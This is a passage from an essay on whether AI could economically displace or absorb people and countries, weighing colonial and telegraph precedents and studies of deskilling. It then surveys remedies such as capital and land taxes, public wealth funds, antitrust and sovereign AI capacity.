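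**People ceasing to learn skills.** Suppose an AI program improves until it beats 85% of human programmers. A student who hears about this may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the next generation of programmers will be worse, and the program might beat 95% of them without having improved. Employers then use it more, and even fewer students learn to program. Carvalho thinks AI could match people sooner than expected because people would be getting worse.

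He expects the decline to spread. Someone who never learns mathematics may find it harder to think abstractly about other things, and children who see few skilled adults at work may not pick up habits such as patience and punctuality. He cites the fall in literacy after the western Roman Empire collapsed as a precedent.

### Does using AI weaken skills?

The first step of this argument has some experimental support. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey did mathematics exercises. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than classmates without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers raised exercise scores by 127% and did little or no harm to exam results.

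Adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things generally learned more than those who let it write the code.

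These studies look at people learning something new, whereas *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, looks at experienced doctors in four Polish clinics. The doctors found growths that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

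AI can also help people learn. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot and a teacher raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average student ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. The comparison group had no extra classes, so the teacher may account for some of the gain.

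Carvalho gives a counterexample of his own. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting a weakness. But audiences and tournaments still wanted human players, which gave Go players a strong reason to keep improving that an accountant may not have.

None of this shows a downward spiral. The studies last from a single session to several months, and they do not test whether young people give up on a profession because they expect AI to outdo them. The colonial comparison is also loose here, since colonial governments took skills away by force, whereas students choose to use a chatbot. The Choctaw may be a closer precedent, because their dependence on the leather trade grew out of their own choices.

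### Telegraph cables before 1914

Aashish Reddy compares AI with the undersea telegraph. By the late 19th century, British companies owned most of the world's cables, and Britain was building a network that came ashore mainly on British territory. Rivals struggled to catch up because cables were expensive and Britain controlled many of the relay stations, as well as the ships that laid and repaired the lines. Customers preferred the network that reached the most places, so it kept growing.

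In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's cables. Germany then had to send overseas messages by radio or over lines that Britain could monitor. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German message offering Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could put similar pressure on countries that rent American computers. The effects could be worse than the late news that followed the loss of cables, because a country that had handed its accounting, design and customer service to a foreign AI would no longer be able to get that work done. Unlike a cable, though, a model can be copied, so a country that had downloaded one could keep using it if it had chips to run it on.

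Britain's control of the cables gave it leverage but displaced no one, and Germany still fought on for four years. The advantage also faded as radio improved and other countries built their own lines. For AI, the cables are good evidence that a country can turn control of a network into political power, but weak evidence that it could keep that power for long.

### "AI colonialism"

Other writers argue that the AI industry already behaves like a colonial power. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* introduces a series of reports from four countries. In Venezuela, companies found cheap workers to label training data during an economic crisis. The series also describes surveillance tools that reinforce racial divisions in South Africa. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, mentions underpaid data workers in Kenya and Colombia, and quotes a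 book by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors that likens the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors.

MIT Technology Review itself points out that the AI industry does not seize land as the conquistadors did or use mass slavery. Data also differs from land because copying it leaves the original in place. A community can still speak its language after recordings of it are used in a commercial model, although it may lose control over who profits. In the New Zealand report, a Māori couple are trying to keep that control while using AI to revive their language.

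These reports show that people can contribute to AI and get little money or say in return. They cover only a handful of chosen cases, so they cannot show how common this is. They also describe nearly the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts. The companies in Venezuela wanted people's labour because it was cheap, whereas displacement becomes likely when AI owners have no use for it. If AI learned to label its own data, the same workers could face both problems in turn, and they would lose the ability to bargain by threatening to stop working.

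### Similarities and differences

The last two columns of this table give a rough judgement of how each feature changes the chance of displacement or absorption by AI owners, compared with the colonial cases.

| Feature | Colonial cases | AI | Displacement | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Killed most people in the Americas, but gave Europeans no such advantage in Asia | No counterpart unless someone releases an engineered virus | Much less likely | Little effect |
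| Distance | Long voyages limited armies and delayed reinforcements | Software crosses borders at once, but robots and soldiers do not | Slightly more likely | More likely |
| Speed | Conquest often took decades, so some rulers had time to rearm | A lead could grow within months if progress speeds up | More likely, but very uncertain | More likely, but very uncertain |
| Shared legal order | Colonised peoples had few rights that the colonisers' courts would enforce | Owners share courts with their fellow citizens, but only treaties with other countries | Less likely within a country, slightly less likely between countries | Little effect |
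| Nuclear weapons | None | Nine states have them | Much less likely for those states and their close allies | Little effect |
| Customers' access to the technology | Guns spread over decades by sale, theft and copying | Customers can rent the best released models or download slightly older ones | Less likely | Could go either way |
| Votes | Very few colonised people could vote for the government that ruled them | Citizens of democracies can vote to tax or break up AI companies | Much less likely in countries where elections still decide policy | Less likely in those countries |
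| Owners who live among those affected | Investors often lived overseas, but settlers lived close by | Many owners live in the same country as the people they might displace | Slightly less likely | Little effect |

The clearest difference is disease, which depopulated much of the Americas before most settlers arrived. AI owners who wanted land would find people still living on it. But disease had little to do with how India's weavers lost their markets or how China lost control of its tariffs, so its absence would not protect weaker groups from being absorbed.

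Similarly, nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but a government could hardly threaten to use them over its own companies' decision to buy foreign AI. The law might even make absorption easier, since it protects a foreign company's right to enforce its contracts and keep the firms it has bought.

Speed is the hardest feature to judge, because a lead is useful only if its holder can exploit it before others copy it. A Portuguese ship took about six months to reach India, and the kingdoms around Cochin had Portuguese cannons within about four decades. AI shortens both the time needed to reach others and the time they need to copy the technology. At present, a lead in models is likely to disappear before its owner can use it to gain control of most physical production, though robots that multiplied quickly could reverse this.

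Access to AI can make customers both richer and more dependent. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own chips is hard to cut off, but one that rents a model and dismisses its staff is in the same position as the firm without accountants.

Living near a more powerful group does not reliably protect people from it. American settlers lived close to the Native nations whose land they took, and English landlords knew the cottagers who lost access to common land through enclosure. People may be better protected if the relatives and friends of AI's owners would also lose out, but the owners could support those people privately without helping anyone else.

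The protection that people get from courts, votes and nearby owners mostly depends on belonging to the same working state as the AI owners. An American without shares in AI companies has all three protections. A farmer in a country that owns no AI has almost none of them against a foreign company, and relies on a government that may need the company's services. If that country also has no nuclear-armed ally, its position is much closer to that of a 19th-century state facing the industrial powers. The treaty ports of China are probably a better precedent for such a country than the conquest of Mexico.

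## What could stop displacement, and what would it take?

The displacement argument depends on all five steps, so preventing any one of them would be enough. Competition policy and national AI projects target the first step, in which AI owners gain a lasting lead. Taxes and shared ownership address the second, because they would give other people part of the income from AI. Shared ownership could also help with the last step, since people who own some of the machines have something to bargain with after their labour has lost its value.

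The third step, in which AI owners stop needing other people's work, is the hardest to prevent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paying job, but he accepts that AI may cause lasting job losses anyway. Under full automation, a subsidised job would be little more than a cash payment that requires people to turn up. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, cite research that supports such a requirement only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or political stability.

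### What could governments tax instead of wages?

Governments now get much of their money from taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax could raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s/(1 + εs),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, the limit is 46% of output. If workers receive 10%, the limit is 9.5%, far below the 25% or so that American governments collect in all taxes today.

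Trammell and Patel want a tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. In the earlier example of two families whose fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year, an annual tax of just under 4% on the faster-growing fortune would keep the gap from widening.

The main drawback would be slower growth. In a fully automated economy, growth comes largely from reinvesting the income from machines. If machines return 20% a year and their owners reinvest everything, the economy grows 38-fold in 20 years. If the government instead takes half of the return and gives it to people who spend it all, the economy grows only about sevenfold. The loss would be smaller if people invested part of what they received.

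Inheritance taxes might do less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of the money people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. But an inheritance tax applies only when someone dies. If a fortune grows 4% a year relative to the average, undoing 30 years of that growth would take a tax of 69%, and undoing 60 years would take about 90%. If people lived longer, the same tax rate would undo less of the growth.

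Korinek and Lockwood would tax spending first. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it at 10% and spend $110 next year. A 50% tax on investment returns leaves $105 next year, which halves the reward for waiting. With a 100% sales tax, the person can buy $50 worth of goods now or $55 worth next year, so the reward for waiting is still 10%. The sales tax works like a tax on existing wealth that people pay as they spend it.

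This plan would collect almost nothing from AI owners who reinvested nearly all their income. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments would then have to tax the capital itself. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. A higher rate raises more at first but leaves less capital to tax later. If machines return 20% a year and owners reinvest whatever the government leaves them, a 12% tax raises three times as much as a 4% tax in the first year. After about 15 years, the 4% tax raises more each year.

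Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption is efficient, but they also want to spread power, and this tax lets a few people go on owning all the machines. If those people expect a later government to cut the tax, they can also put off spending until it does.

### Why do taxes on capital need international agreement?

Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years, but if it returns 100%, this happens within a year.

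The machines in the high-tax country also wear out or become obsolete. Chips that lose 30% of their value each year are worth about half as much after two years. Automated factories need no skilled workers, so their owners have fewer reasons to stay in a country with high taxes.

Large countries can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Swiss banks would have lost far more than Americans if they had been cut off from the American economy. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

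Recent attempts at international tax cooperation are not encouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the agreement's main rules, after Congress considered retaliatory taxes. The same month, Canada dropped a separate tax on digital services to restart trade talks with the United States. Since most of the largest AI companies are American, a worldwide tax on AI capital would need American support.

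A tax on spending is harder to escape because people are less willing to move abroad than to invest there. But it would raise revenue from AI profits only in countries where AI owners live and spend. Other governments could tax the AI services their residents buy, as they now tax other purchases, though customers would bear part of that tax.

### Would a land tax raise enough?

A land tax avoids the two main problems with taxing capital, because owners cannot move land abroad and taxing it does not reduce the amount of it. But the government cannot collect more than the land earns, since nobody would want to own land that was taxed at more than that. Natural resources now earn at most about 5% of world income, so even a 100% tax on them would raise only about a fifth of what American governments now collect, measured as a share of output. Governments could raise more by including urban land,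 as long as people and businesses still pay to be near one another.

Even this limited revenue could keep everyone out of poverty in a much richer economy. If output grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of today's output. AI owners could still receive most of the other 95%. A land tax could do more to limit inequality later, if land and energy became scarce enough to earn most of the world's income.

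### Who should own the machines?

A government could send people cash, give them shares or own shares on their behalf. Epoch AI compares how much control each option gives people over the capital as well as the income.

| | Who controls the capital | What happens if a company moves abroad | How the scheme could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Private owners, within laws made by elected politicians | The government may lose the tax revenue | A later government cuts the payments |
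| Public wealth fund | The government, as a shareholder | The fund still receives dividends | Politicians spend the fund or misuse its votes |
| Individual shares | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Citizens still receive dividends | People sell their shares, or owners with more votes ignore them |

Cash lets people decide what they need, and they could use it to buy shares. Epoch AI gives several reasons a government might provide shares instead. Some people would save too little, and a few very rich owners could threaten everyone else's freedom. A large fund could also invest in private companies that small savers cannot invest in themselves.

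Alaska and Norway have turned oil revenue into public wealth funds. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the money in the fund but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, as the state now uses much of the fund's income to run the government.

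Norway's government has saved most of its oil revenue since 1996. Its fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $360,000 per Norwegian, and it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Norway spends the money through the government's budget, with a guideline of about 3% of the fund a year, rather than sending people cheques. Owning so many foreign shares has limited Norway's choices. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules on selling shares, partly because the government feared that they would force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

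The Alaskan and Norwegian funds show that a government can save for decades without spending everything. But both bought their shares with oil money, and a country without such income would have to tax or borrow first. It would also do better to buy before AI profits push up share prices.

Individual ownership can end quickly if people are free to sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and investors built up large stakes. A ban on sales could prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling to pay for an emergency. Lawmakers could also weaken the ban, as Congress did when it loosened the Dawes Act's limits on land sales before they were due to expire.

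Epoch AI also considers giving each citizen a switch that could turn off some valuable machines. Citizens could use their switches together, much like a strike, and so keep a form of power they now get from their work. The idea is mainly a thought experiment, and Epoch AI warns of immense risks if such a switch controlled critical infrastructure. AI owners would also have a strong incentive to build machines without the switch.

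### What have governments and companies done so far?

The United States enacted a small ownership scheme in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add more. The accounts hold funds of American shares, and children generally cannot withdraw the money before the year they turn 18. The accounts held more than $9 billion by December 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That would be about $120 for every American under 18.

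The US government has also taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In June 2026, President Trump suggested that the public could own part of companies such as OpenAI, but there was no legal mechanism for this at the time (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026). The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion, which is at most about $300 per American or $12 per person worldwide. Diamandis calculates that this fund and a SpaceX gift to American children together equal about two days of Americans' pay.

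The largest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The shares would go into a public fund, which Sanders's office values at about $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% a year would give each American a little over $1,000.

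People might not receive that money at first. The fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable, as Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A $1,000 payment would not replace a salary, but it would rise to about $20,000 without any new law if the companies became 20 times as valuable and paid out 5% of their value.

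A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. This would give the public more control than cash payments would. But the commission would control half the shares of every large American AI company, and a president with a friendly Senate might be able to capture it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail, although the bill forbids using the fund for bailouts. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the public as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation and Chinese competition.

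Public ownership is popular, at least in principle. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. If Sanders's bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it. The bill would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

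AI companies have made milder proposals. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suggested funding a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, or giving everyone a capital account. These proposals do not bind either company. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology shares.

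### Could competition policy prevent a lasting lead?

Competition authorities can block mergers and punish companies that shut out rivals. In recent decades, American regulators have judged such cases mainly by their effect on consumers. Carvalho wants them to return to an older aim of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which was to keep economic power from turning into political power.

Carvalho also wants regulators to trace who controls which companies. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another controls both, but has a claim to only 26% of the second company's profits. In his example with three layers of companies, an owner with holdings worth $90 billion controls businesses worth $300 billion.

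Such links can make an industry look more competitive than it is. Regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If computing capacity at the end of 2025 stands in for market share, the five leading developers score about 2,200. Counting Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one company raises the score to about 3,200. Google holds only a minority stake in Anthropic, so the higher score overstates its influence and the lower one understates it.

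The main objection is that a country could weaken its own AI companies and help a foreign rival. If the United States split a leading developer in two, each half would have less computing power for training its next model, while China could keep its best teams together. Carvalho accepts that regulators must weigh innovation and security, but he argues that a company too far ahead has less reason to innovate, and that depending on a few companies makes a country more vulnerable to attacks and shared mistakes. Regulators could also stop AI companies from buying chipmakers and power suppliers, which would leave research teams intact.

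Trammell and Patel mention a nearly opposite proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would merge the leading projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. Ordinary investors could then buy shares, but the arrangement would be dangerous if the companies became more powerful than their regulators.

Carvalho expects the strongest resistance to competition policy to come from AI companies' lobbying. Partly for this reason, he would choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These legislators would have no election campaigns for companies to fund, but they would also have less experience and might come to rely on advice from the AI systems they were supposed to regulate.

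Competition could lower AI owners' profits and still leave workers with very little. If ten companies sold equally good robots, the price of robots would fall, and employers would have even less reason to hire people. Competition policy therefore works best alongside taxes or shared ownership.

### What could countries with little AI do?

Carvalho urges American allies to build their own AI systems, much as Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons. A country that rents all its AI could lose access in a dispute. It would also lose income tax as machines replaced workers, and could find it hard to tax the foreign companies that supplied the machines.

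Several countries have started building their own AI computing capacity, but on a small scale. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer opened with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were H100s, all five together would have less than a third of OpenAI's capacity. The chips would come mostly from American designers, so the US government could restrict further supplies.

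Smaller countries could run open-weight models on their own chips instead of trying to match the leaders in AI. Their hospitals, banks and tax offices could then keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off. This is probably the best value for most countries, but it would work less well if developers stopped publishing their best models. The poorest countries would need reliable electricity first.

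Countries can also bargain with minerals. China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 helped persuade the United States to agree to a trade truce. China's bargaining power came largely from its refineries, which take years to replace, so a country that only mines ore would have less. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to make companies refine it there. Exports of processed nickel soared, but Chinese companies own most of the refining capacity, so Indonesia does not control the new industry.

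Most countries have limited bargaining power over data centre sites, because companies can build elsewhere. Governments could negotiate together to avoid competing to offer the lowest taxes, but this may not work for long. After oil exporters quadrupled the price of oil in 1973 and 1974, buyers found other suppliers and used less oil. While companies still want a site or a mineral, a government could ask for shares or guaranteed computing capacity as well as rent. Botswana similarly took a half share in its main diamond company.

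A country with nothing to withhold would depend on agreements to share the benefits of AI. The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, is one model. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the organization during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations, in return for access to samples of dangerous germs and data about them. Governments left the detailed rules for later negotiations. A similar exchange might not work for AI, because its owners, unlike drug companies, might need nothing from the poorest countries.

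Carvalho gives the United States a selfish reason to share: allies whose economies had been severely weakened might turn to China. This reason could help Japan or France, but it does much less for a poor country that neither the United States nor China needs.

Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits, in what Korinek and Lockwood call a windfall clause. Suppose a company agreed to give away 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. If its profits reached 3% of today's output, it would owe roughly $460 billion a year, about twice what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. No company's profits are close to the 1% threshold now, so signing would currently cost nothing. If payments came due, the recipients would probably need a court in the company's home country to enforce the promise.
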